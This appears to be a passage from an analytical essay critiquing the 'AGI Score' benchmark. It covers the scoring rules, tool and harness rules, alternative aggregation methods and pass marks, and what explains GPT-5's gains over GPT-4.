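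| Adaptation | Fewer than 15 errors at card sorting (sufficient) | 0 of 1 |

To test induction, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote two private sets of Raven's matrices, which are grids of patterns with one missing. Each set has a version in words and a version in pictures. The grader converts the system's result on each set to a percentile among people and averages the two. An average below 50 earns no points, 50 to just under 90 earns one, and 90 or more earns two. For example, a system at the 94th and 88th percentiles on the worded puzzles would average 91 and earn two points.

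The paper gives GPT-5 two of the four points for induction without saying where they came from. The split in the table follows from an article by Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom co-wrote the paper. They write that models do worse than most people on Raven's matrices when the puzzles are shown as pictures. That puts the models below the 50th percentile, which earns no points, so both points must have come from the worded version.

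In the card-sorting test, the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning, and the player has to notice the change and work out the new rule. GPT-5 got no point for this test, but the paper doesn't report how many errors it made, which could have been 16 or 60. It also doesn't report GPT-5's accuracy on the other reasoning tests.

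Keeping the matrices private stops developers from training on them. It also prevents anyone else from repeating the test behind four of the ten reasoning points, although other graders could use their own matrices.

### Zero for memory storage

Memory storage has 4 points for linking things together, 3 for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and 3 for exact recall. The system has to recall a new 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experience, match faces to names, and keep following a user's stylistic preferences a week later without a reminder.

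Few of these tasks have numerical pass marks. One that does is recalling a list of 10 to 20 words. To pass, the system must recall at least 90% of the list, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be correct. A system that remembers 18 out of 20 words passes if it adds one wrong word (18 of 19 correct, or 95%) but fails if it adds three (18 of 21, or 86%).

Throughout this domain, the grader must start a new session before asking the questions and must turn off external tools. Without tools, GPT-5 can't carry anything from one session to the next, so a grader could have predicted its score of zero from the rules and the model's design, without running any tasks. The zero is still informative about the model, but it isn't a measurement in the way a percentile on matrix puzzles is.

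The rule about new sessions matters because, in a single session, some models could look back at the story and appear to remember it. Someone who read at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 480,000 words in two days, and these models can fit that much text into their context window.

### Graders and human comparisons

Although Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to differ, they don't report having two people grade GPT-5 independently, which is the usual way to find out how much a score depends on the grader. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

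κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders judge the same 100 one-point tasks, each passes 57, and they agree on 90. By chance alone they would agree on about 51 (0.57² + 0.43² = 0.51), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.51) ÷ 0.49, or about 0.8, which most researchers would accept. But both graders would publish a total of 57% while disagreeing about ten tasks, so matching totals aren't enough to show that the grading is reliable.

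The paper doesn't report a human comparison group of its own and takes its human standards from many sources. The thresholds for deduction and theory of mind are the human scores published with those benchmarks. In science and history, the standard is the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at school. According to the paper, that grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better of those who sit the exams. For fluency tasks, such as listing uses for a pencil, the system has to match "the typical well-educated adult", but the paper doesn't specify how many uses that person would list. No group of well-educated adults seems to have taken the whole battery, so we don't know what such a person would score.

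### Long contexts and search as workarounds

Tools are banned in the memory tests because of concern about "capability contortions", workarounds that make up for a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues think these create a "brittle illusion of general capability" and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

One example from Hendrycks and colleagues is a developer loading an entire codebase into a long context window, so that the model answers as if it had learned the code. The computation required grows quickly with the length of the text, because attention in a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. Processing n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many. They also say that long contexts can overload a model's attention.

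Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is search used in place of recall. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages related to a question and pastes them into the context window before the model answers. They say this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall the facts in its parameters, and it has no memory of its own that new experience can update.

Graders turn search on for current affairs, which is worth one point and includes questions such as who the US president is. They turn it off for the four points on hallucinations. Allowing search for current affairs makes sense because nobody can know this week's news without looking at it. But a person who reads the news still remembers it the next day, while the model has to look it up again.

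### Whether written reasoning is a workaround too

GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, so it could write out step-by-step reasoning before some of its answers. One objection is that this is also a capability contortion. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next token. Writing down intermediate steps gives it more computation and somewhere to keep partial results.

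One of the paper's sample questions is 2,405 × 61, with tools turned off. A model can write that 2,405 × 60 is 144,300, then add 2,405 to get 146,705. The rules allow it to use its writing skill to make up for weak calculation, but they don't allow a calculator.

If some workarounds count and others don't, graders need a principle for telling them apart, and the paper doesn't state one. The principle can't be how much computation or time a workaround takes. Long contexts take a lot of computation, but so does training a large language model, and written reasoning is slow enough that the paper mentions it when discussing GPT-5's low score for speed. Excluding everything outside the model doesn't work either. That would rule out search engines, but it wouldn't separate long context windows from written reasoning, because the reasoning is written inside the context window and both are equally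 part of the model.

A better principle is to give the system whatever help a human test-taker gets. People may think before they answer but may not look things up, so the system may reason in writing but not search. Applied strictly, this principle would forbid written reasoning in working-memory tests, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss, because psychologists don't let people write down the digits they are supposed to be holding in mind.

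Graders could also ignore the mechanism and check whether a workaround works across the full range of situations the ability is for. A long context window would fail as a memory because it fills up after enough days of work. A set of notes would pass if the system kept, updated and consulted them at the right moments for a year. This approach seems closest to the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues started from, which is based on matching what an educated adult can do. But the tests would take much longer.

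### One memory under three rules

The choice of rule affects memory storage most. The totals below are upper limits worked out from the task descriptions, and nobody has measured them.

| Rule | What survives into a new session | Memory storage | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Nothing | 0 | 57 |
| Product with its own memory | Saved notes and past conversations, as text | Up to 6 | Up to 63 |
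| Any tool | Full recordings that the model can search | Up to 10 | Up to 67 |

A product with a perfect text memory could earn one point each for user preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short sequences and lists. It would miss two points for matching faces and voices to names, another for films and another for diagrams. It is unclear whether the published rule already permits such a product, because the rule forbids "external tools" and gives internet search as its only example.

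If graders allowed any tool, GPT-5 could probably also get some or all of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. Khoja and Hiscott say that it gave false answers to more than 30% of the test questions without the internet, and most short factual questions are easy to look up. All four points would bring the same model's total to 71%, 14 points above the published score.

The any-tool rule is too lenient for measuring memory. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories, could have passed some of these tests with a notebook, but that would not have shown that his memory had recovered. The bare-model rule, however, could oddly give different scores to two systems that behaved identically. The memory module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest would be part of the model, so its contents would count, while the same information in a text file might not.

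The strict rule makes most sense for diagnosis, and Hendrycks and colleagues present their framework partly as a diagnostic tool. An engineer who wants to know what the network lacks should turn off everything that compensates for it. But a test of whether a system can do what an educated adult does should use the system in the form its users will get.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing the whole system. They criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

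They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others. Mathematics and reading, which are worth ten points each in the AGI Score, don't have their own categories. The researchers leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it separately.

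The procedure has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks that they have kept private, and an independent party audits the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least a high-school education, which is a lower standard than "well-educated". Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each of the ten faculties and report these percentiles as a profile.

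For example, a system that outperformed 120 out of 200 people at reasoning would be at the 60th percentile. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to report this uncertainty, along with the uncertainty that comes from badly chosen tasks and from systems that give different answers each time.

The procedure would supply the human comparison group that the AGI Score lacks. It would also treat memory differently, giving credit to a product that remembers by saving notes. Burnell and colleagues care only about how well a system keeps track of information over time. They say that terms like "long-term memory" describe mechanisms in the human brain, which may not be relevant to AI.

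Those who favour testing whole systems have practical reasons. Developers often don't disclose how their products work, and the parts may not be separable. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to what the deployed system does. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and nobody tests those one at a time before deciding whether a person is intelligent.

Burnell and colleagues admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools also make it harder to isolate a single faculty, as their tasks are meant to do. If a system can search the internet, a question about a historical event no longer tests its memory. They leave such problems to be settled test by test, but insist that the people in the comparison group get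 the same tools, which makes the comparison fair even though it doesn't isolate the faculty.

The framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Entries closed on 16 April and the results were due on 1 June, but there seems to be no official announcement of the winners.

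### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter. In this test, the player has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize ran Astra with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. It also used a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The results depended on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize asked for:

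| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

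OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

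OpenAI has an interest in people using its own settings, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion. Human players keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapter seems fairer if a system should be treated like a human test-taker. ARC Prize partly disagrees. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms. It now publishes both scores.

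The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because both the model and the harness contributed. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves the model's own work and doesn't supply solutions to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help. Sol played the public games and Astra played a semi-private set, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 60 points is hard to explain unless Astra is much better at the games.

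In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own programs to find a way through a maze and predict how guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested couldn't run code and had no scratch pad.

### Scores for newer models

New ARC-AGI-3 results continue to appear, but nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for any model released in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a provider adapter. The AGI Society didn't grade Astra on the ten abilities in its September comparison, and the Hendrycks and colleagues project page lists AGI Scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

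The 57% therefore describes a model from August 2025, and current models could score considerably higher. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to only a small part of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues say the benchmark is related to their adaptation test, which is worth one point out of 100. A grader would still want to see how many errors Astra makes when sorting cards.

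## Combining the ability scores and setting a pass mark

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores for the ten domains, each worth ten points. The total is therefore the plain average of the ten percentages, and a point gained in one domain offsets a point lost in another.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates two assumptions behind totals like this. One is commensurability, the assumption that a point stands for the same amount of ability wherever it comes from. In the AGI Score, a system earns one point for handling letters and words, such as counting the r's in "raspberry", and one point for getting from school-level to competition-level geometry. Counting these points as equal is a convention, since nobody has measured whether they are.

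The other assumption is compensability, the idea that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90%, with full marks everywhere except for a zero in long-term memory storage. A system with nine points in every domain would also score 90%, but it would have small faults everywhere instead of being unable to retain what it was told the day before. Each domain is capped at ten points, so a system that is far better than people at mathematics gets no extra credit. The cap limits how much a strength can compensate for a weakness, but doesn't prevent it.

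Their own engine analogy suggests a different rule. If the weakest component limits an engine's power, the natural score for a mind is its lowest domain score, which is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott also say that the whole system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-5 was no improvement on GPT-4, which is hard to believe, since GPT-5 gained six points in mathematics and seven in reasoning.

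Whether a gap is a bottleneck depends on the job. Translating a letter requires no memory of last week, but managing a building project does. Reynolds gives the example of a legal memo that cites a case nobody can find, a fault that skill with numbers can't make up for. Adding up points is a reasonable way to describe how many of the listed abilities a system has covered, but a poor guide to whether it can do work that needs all of them.

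### Averages that penalise a weak domain

There are rules between the plain average and the lowest score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies a family of averages called generalised means to the ten domains:

M_p = (Σ s_i^p / n)^(1/p)

Here s_i is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

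A system with 100% in one domain and 25% in another has an arithmetic mean of 62.5%, a geometric mean of 50% and a harmonic mean of 40%. If both scores were 62.5%, all three means would be 62.5%, so the gap between the means shows how uneven the scores are.

Fourati's proposed measure averages M_p over every p from −1 to 1 instead of using a single value of p. This average corresponds to the area under a curve of M_p against p. The results use the first version of the AGI Score paper, in which GPT-5 scored 58%.

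| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

Fourati argues that the stricter rules suit general intelligence better because human abilities depend on one another. Weak working memory, for instance, can limit reasoning. That is a good reason to distrust the plain average, but it doesn't show that a zero in any one domain should drastically lower the total. A measure of general intelligence shouldn't put a well-educated deaf adult closer to GPT-5 than to a hearing adult with full marks, as Fourati's method can. The deaf adult could lose 12 points, which would still leave 88% on the AGI Score but only about 37% by Fourati's method.

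### How the floor changes the result

GPT-5's geometric mean ought to be zero, because one of its ten scores is zero and anything multiplied by zero is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with a floor of 0.000001. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the other nine multiply to about 0.00907, so the calculation is:

(0.00907 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.157

Nothing about GPT-5 determines that floor. The table shows what other floors would give, using the same scores.

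| Score put in place of the zero | Geometric mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one point out of ten) | 50% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 29% |
| 0.000001 (Fourati's choice) | 16% | 24% |
| 0.00000001 | 10% | 23% |
| No floor | 0% | 22% |

The 10% in the table matters because Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100. Relative to full marks, a floor of 0.000001 is a hundred times smaller on that scale than on a 0-to-1 scale, and GPT-5's geometric mean comes to about 10%. The published 16% fits the 0-to-1 scale, which Fourati uses in an appendix. Using the later total of 57% would lower each figure by roughly one percentage point or less.

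Lowering the floor affects the headline 24% less than it affects the geometric mean. Shrinking the floor to nothing reduces the headline figure by only two percentage points, because the half of the range where p is negative already contributes almost nothing. Raising the floor changes the figure much more, and there is a case for raising it. Fourati describes the floor as something like the smallest competence a test could detect. Graders of the AGI Score mostly award whole points, so the smallest success they can record in a domain is usually one point out of ten. Setting the floor at that level doubles the headline figure to 49%.

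The same arithmetic makes the measure extremely sensitive to a first success. If GPT-5 earned a single point for memory storage, perhaps by recalling a list of words the next day, its AGI Score would rise by one point and its area score by 25. Two more points for memory would then add only about six to the area score. Fourati gives a similar example, in which a hypothetical successor scores 30% for memory storage, and takes the large gain as a sign that fixing the weakest ability matters most. Some of the gain is real, since a system that remembers a little is more useful than one that remembers nothing, but most of it comes from the memory score rising above a floor of one in a million.

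Fourati also calls 24% an upper bound, because the domain scores are averages that hide weaknesses. Using a geometric mean inside each domain as well would cut GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to about 1%, because it scored zero for distinguishing speech sounds, for rhythm and for judging music. This seems too strict, since many intelligent people can't keep a beat, and one who scored zero for rhythm would keep only about a quarter of the marks for hearing. The 24% also isn't an upper bound, because a larger floor would raise it.

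### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports the area score by pointing out that it is closer than the plain average to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is nearer to its area score of 24% than to its plain average of 58%. GPT-4's area score of 7% is close to its result of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

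This is weak evidence because it covers two models, each compared with a different test, and 24% is more than double the lower of GPT-5's two results. There is also no reason to expect the percentages to be equal, since one is the share of a set of puzzles that a model solved and the other summarises ten domains, including hearing and speed. They differ in Fourati's second example, where Gemini 3 Pro had an area score of 67% on a set of 17 benchmarks but scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17.

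Later results make the match look like a coincidence of timing. The AI firm IntuitionLabs lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, both from 2026. Those models have no published AGI Scores, but a system with a zero for memory storage can't get an area score above about 38%, even with full marks in the other nine domains. Unless graders would credit these models with long-term memory, each model's ARC-AGI-2 score must be at least 45 points higher than its area score.

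Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the plain average beside the stricter figures. Fourati also writes that a system with a bottleneck in an essential faculty can't be said to have achieved a given fraction of AGI. That seems right, and it applies to both the 24% and 57% figures.

### Changing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Anyone can test alternative weights on the published scores. The table uses GPT-5's later total of 57%.

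| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage counts double | 25% | 52% |
| Memory storage counts for half the total | 15% | 32% |
| Without speed and hearing | 30% | 60% |
| Without general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 13% | 40% |

Modest changes to the weights make little difference to the total score. Doubling the weight of memory storage lowers GPT-4's total by two or three points and GPT-5's by five. Someone might leave out speed because they think it depends too much on hardware, and hearing because they think a mind doesn't need it, but leaving out both raises each model's total by only three points.

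Larger changes to the weights affect the score more. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the domains that depend most on what people have written down, supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Without them, GPT-5 scores 40%, which would make "halfway to AGI", a common summary of the 57%, sound too generous. The distance to 100% therefore depends partly on what the person choosing the weights thinks is important, but no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain.

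The parts within a domain are weighted too. Speech recognition accounts for four of the ten points for hearing, and GPT-5 gets all four. If the five parts of hearing counted equally, GPT-5's hearing score would drop from 60% to 33% and its total would fall by almost three points. Resolving some of the arguments about whole domains would change the total by less.

Reynolds adds that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. A domain affects comparisons between systems only if their scores in it differ. Memory storage has a tenth of the weight, but as long as every system scores zero in it, it doesn't affect their ranking or the gaps between their total scores. A developer who wanted to overtake a rival could ignore it and gain points more easily in other domains.

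### Why 100%, and why 95%

A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% whatever the weights and the value of p. The disputes about averaging therefore affect only scores below 100%, including any pass mark set below that level.

This is also the best reason for setting the mark at 100%. When the scores are added together, only a full total guarantees that nothing on the list is missing. A mark of 90% would let the system with no long-term memory pass. Khoja and Hiscott use a mark of 95% to forecast when AGI will arrive, but don't explain why they chose it. They first defined it as a score above 95%, and Khoja later restated it as 95% or more. Both versions exclude the system with no long-term memory, because a system that loses at most five points must get at least half marks in every domain.

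Half marks on an ability can still leave a serious gap. Avoiding hallucinations is worth four points, so a system could fail that test completely and still score 96%. Another could score 96% with no marks for associative memory, which would leave it unable to match a name to a new face, follow a user's preferences or learn an office procedure. Setting the pass mark slightly below 100% allows for grading mistakes, but a better rule would also set a minimum for each important ability.

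The opposite worry is that people might fail, because some of the requirements are steep. Full marks in algebra and geometry require solving problems like those in school mathematics competitions. A historian who has forgotten calculus (two points), can't do competition-level algebra, geometry or probability (three) and never reached the top exam grade in any science (two) would lose seven points. With full marks for everything else, the historian would get 93%, below even the forecast's mark. Other rules are more lenient. A system can get both science points with two of physics, chemistry and biology, so a full score doesn't require knowing everything on the syllabus.

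Shorter batteries give some idea of how educated adults would do. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* (Iverson and Karr, 2021) analysed healthy Americans' scores on five short tests of working memory, memory for events, processing speed, attention and mental flexibility. Of the 292 people with at least 16 years of education, only 17.8% reached the median for their age on all five tests, and on average they reached it on 2.9. One person scored at or above the 91st percentile on all five.

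These tests rank people against each other, while many tasks in the AGI Score have fixed standards that nearly every adult would meet, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. We therefore can't determine from these tests what share of educated adults would score 100%. But they do show how quickly the share of people who pass falls when they must meet a standard on every test. In the whole sample, 62.3% had at least one score in the bottom quarter.

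The ARC puzzles show the same thing at a higher level. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved the full set. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. A human score of 100% on that test is the combined score of a group, so requiring a machine to reach 100% alone sets a higher standard than those individual people met.

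A pass mark of 100% is therefore reasonable if the aim is to ensure that any system that passes has every listed ability. But many educated adults would probably score lower, so it makes less sense as the minimum for general intelligence.

### What percentiles would change

The percentile profiles proposed by Burnell and colleagues avoid some of these problems. Nobody would have to decide how many points of geometry equal a point of hearing, and the profile would show how hard the standard is for people to meet.

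Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together, because most people are above the median on at least one. In Iverson and Karr's full sample of 730 people, only 9.3% were below the median on all five tests, so a system exactly at the median on every test would have beaten only those people on all five. A system at the 98th percentile on every test would have beaten about 90% of the sample on all five.

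Burnell and colleagues don't set a pass mark. They say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, since no sample captures the full range of human ability. A pass mark could be based on how much a person's scores normally vary across abilities. Among the educated adults in Iverson and Karr's study, 36.0% had at least one score in the bottom 16%, but only 6.2% had one in the bottom 2%. Under a reasonable standard, a system might pass despite being mediocre at a few things, as most people are, but fail if it had a weakness that hardly any healthy adult has. GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage, would then fail whatever its total score.

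## Finding what produced the gain between model generations

The argument that the AGI Scores support scaling assumes that GPT-4 and GPT-5 have the same architecture and differ in scale, and concludes that scale must have produced the 30-point rise. Nobody outside OpenAI can fully check this. But Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for the parts of each domain, and OpenAI has disclosed some of what changed between the two models.

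### The 30 points, part by part

The table matches each gain to a change that could explain it.

| Domain | Gain | Parts that improved | Possible explanation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | Deduction 2, induction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1 | Training to reason before answering | Training documented, effect inferred |
| Mathematical ability | 6 | Geometry 2, calculus 2, algebra 1, probability 1 | The same training | Training documented, effect inferred |
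| Auditory processing | 6 | Speech recognition 4, voice 2 | Sound added | Documented |
| Reading and writing | 4 | English usage 2, letters 1, long documents 1 | Longer context window, better handling of letters | Explanation given by Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Visual processing | 4 | Perception 2, generation 2 | Images added | Documented |
| Working memory | 2 | Visual 1, cross-modal 1 | Images added | Inferred |
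| General knowledge | 1 | Culture 1 | Search, images or sound added | Inferred |

Vision, hearing and working memory account for 12 of the 30 points, all for tasks that involve images or sound. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could handle neither. The point for culture may belong with these 12, because graders test current affairs with a search engine and popular culture partly with pictures and songs. Khoja and Hiscott also list image and audio support among GPT-5's main improvements, along with mathematics and a much larger context window.

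A system with no microphone scores zero for hearing, and so does one that receives sound but understands none of it. Giving the first system a microphone may raise its score a lot without improving its thinking. The 12 points are real gains, since a well-educated adult can usually see and hear, but they are poor evidence that a bigger network thinks better.

The size of this part of the rise also depends on which version of GPT-4 the grader starts from. A version that accepted images already existed in 2023, when Mitchell tested it on ConceptARC. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) explains that the original ChatGPT Voice used one model to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply and a third model to read it aloud. A grader who allowed GPT-4 these additions would presumably have given it some points for perception, transcription and voice, so the rise would have been smaller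 than 30 points even though the language model was the same.

Some improvements also earn no points. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott report scores of 43.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, 70.8% for GPT-5, and 88.9% for people. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning, and its MindCube score was far below the 90% that graders require. Explaining the 30 points is therefore a narrower task than explaining all the progress between the two models.

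### Whether GPT-5 was one model

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI lists GPT-4o as the fast model's predecessor and o3 as the reasoning model's. It kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, and it planned to merge everything into a single model later. Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions of both models.

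Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which a router chooses the model, so the 57% is the score of a system made up of at least two models and the router. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI deliberately blurs what "the model" is when it presents GPT-5, since routing and reasoning settings now count as part of it.

The voice probably came from yet another model. OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-5* lists text and images as inputs and only text as output, marks audio as "not supported", and lists image generation as a separate tool. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's voice mode just got a major upgrade*, published after the release of GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, reports that paying users' voice sessions still started with GPT-4o. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) likewise describes the voice mode that OpenAI replaced in July 2026 as based on a model from the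 GPT-4o era.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which product they used for the hearing tests. If it was ChatGPT's voice mode, an older model earned the six points for hearing. A separate image generator probably earned the two points for visual generation. If both are true, GPT-5's own language models scored 49, and eight of the 30 points gained came from connecting other models to them.

It is mostly unknown whether these models share an architecture. OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023 as a transformer-style model but withheld its size, training data and training computation. The training section of the GPT-5 system card doesn't give the system's architecture, size or amount of computation. GPT-5's parts may well all be transformers, but joining several of them with a router changes the system's design in a way that training a single network for longer can't.

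### Reasoning, mathematics and reading

The largest documented change to the language models themselves is reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps behind the successful ones more likely. OpenAI says its reasoning models learned this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, and that they write a long private chain of thought before answering.

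This is probably the main reason for the 13 points gained in reasoning and mathematics, though nobody has shown it directly. Khoja and Hiscott write that GPT-4 struggled with simple logic puzzles, while reasoning models such as GPT-5 come close to human fluency, especially in text. They call the first reasoning models, from 2024, a "standard breakthrough", which they rank above routine engineering but below a change on the scale of the transformer. Better training text or a larger network could also have helped with calculus and geometry.

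Writing more before answering doesn't explain the whole improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5's reasoning model did better than o3 while producing 50 to 80% less text. OpenAI must have improved something in training as well.

A grader could narrow this down by scoring GPT-5's fast and reasoning models separately on the ten abilities. The gap between their scores would be a rough estimate of what reasoning adds. It would also help to score GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 without reasoning training. Nobody seems to have published either set of scores.

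Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's weaker reading and writing to three limits. It had trouble with the letters inside tokens, its context window was small, and its working memory was imprecise, so it did badly at counting letters, reading long documents and proofreading. GPT-5's context window holds 400,000 tokens, while the standard GPT-4 of 2023 held about 8,000. Lengthening the window is partly scaling, because it takes more computation, and partly redesign, because developers usually also have to change how the network represents the position of each token.

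### What would isolate scale

To measure the effect of scale, a researcher would train models of several sizes with the same design, kind of data and training method, so that only size differed. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because other things changed along with size.

The published OpenAI results closest to this experiment come from three reasoning models in the GPT-5 family. OpenAI tested them without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and also reported results for two older models.

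| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5 thinking, mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5 thinking, nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| o3 (older, full size) | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| o4-mini (older, small) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models gave far fewer correct answers, so size seems to matter a great deal for storing facts. It mattered much less for hallucination. The mini model gave fewer wrong answers than the full-sized one because it declined to answer about half the questions. Its predecessor, o4-mini, gave about as many correct answers but almost never declined, and was wrong three times out of four. Training must be the main reason the newer mini model declined more often, since a difference in size would probably have changed the number of correct answers too.

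The full-sized reasoning model recalled hardly more facts than o3. If the number of facts a model stores depends strongly on its size, this suggests that OpenAI did not make the network much larger. This evidence is weak, because recall also depends on the training text and OpenAI may have built the small models differently. But it fits poorly with the idea that GPT-5 was simply a larger version of earlier models.

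Correlations between scores and training computation, such as those Hendrycks and colleagues cite, are less informative about causes. The developers who can afford the most computation also tend to have the best data and researchers, so a correlation across companies and years mixes the effect of scale with the effects of better data and researchers.

The same problem can affect estimates of how much methods have improved. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses Parker Whitfill's criticism of a study that the article's author co-wrote. The study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of improvement up to nine times slower.

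### Experiments that separate the causes

Researchers can run controlled experiments on small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10 units of computation to match what the old one did with 100, the gain is tenfold.

The researchers took a small modern transformer and reversed improvements made since 2017, such as new ways of encoding word order. Most of these had saved less than half the computation. With four of them reversed together, the transformer still improved with scale at almost the same rate. The older LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, improved more slowly with scale. The transformer's advantage over it grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, so the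 better architecture helped larger models more.

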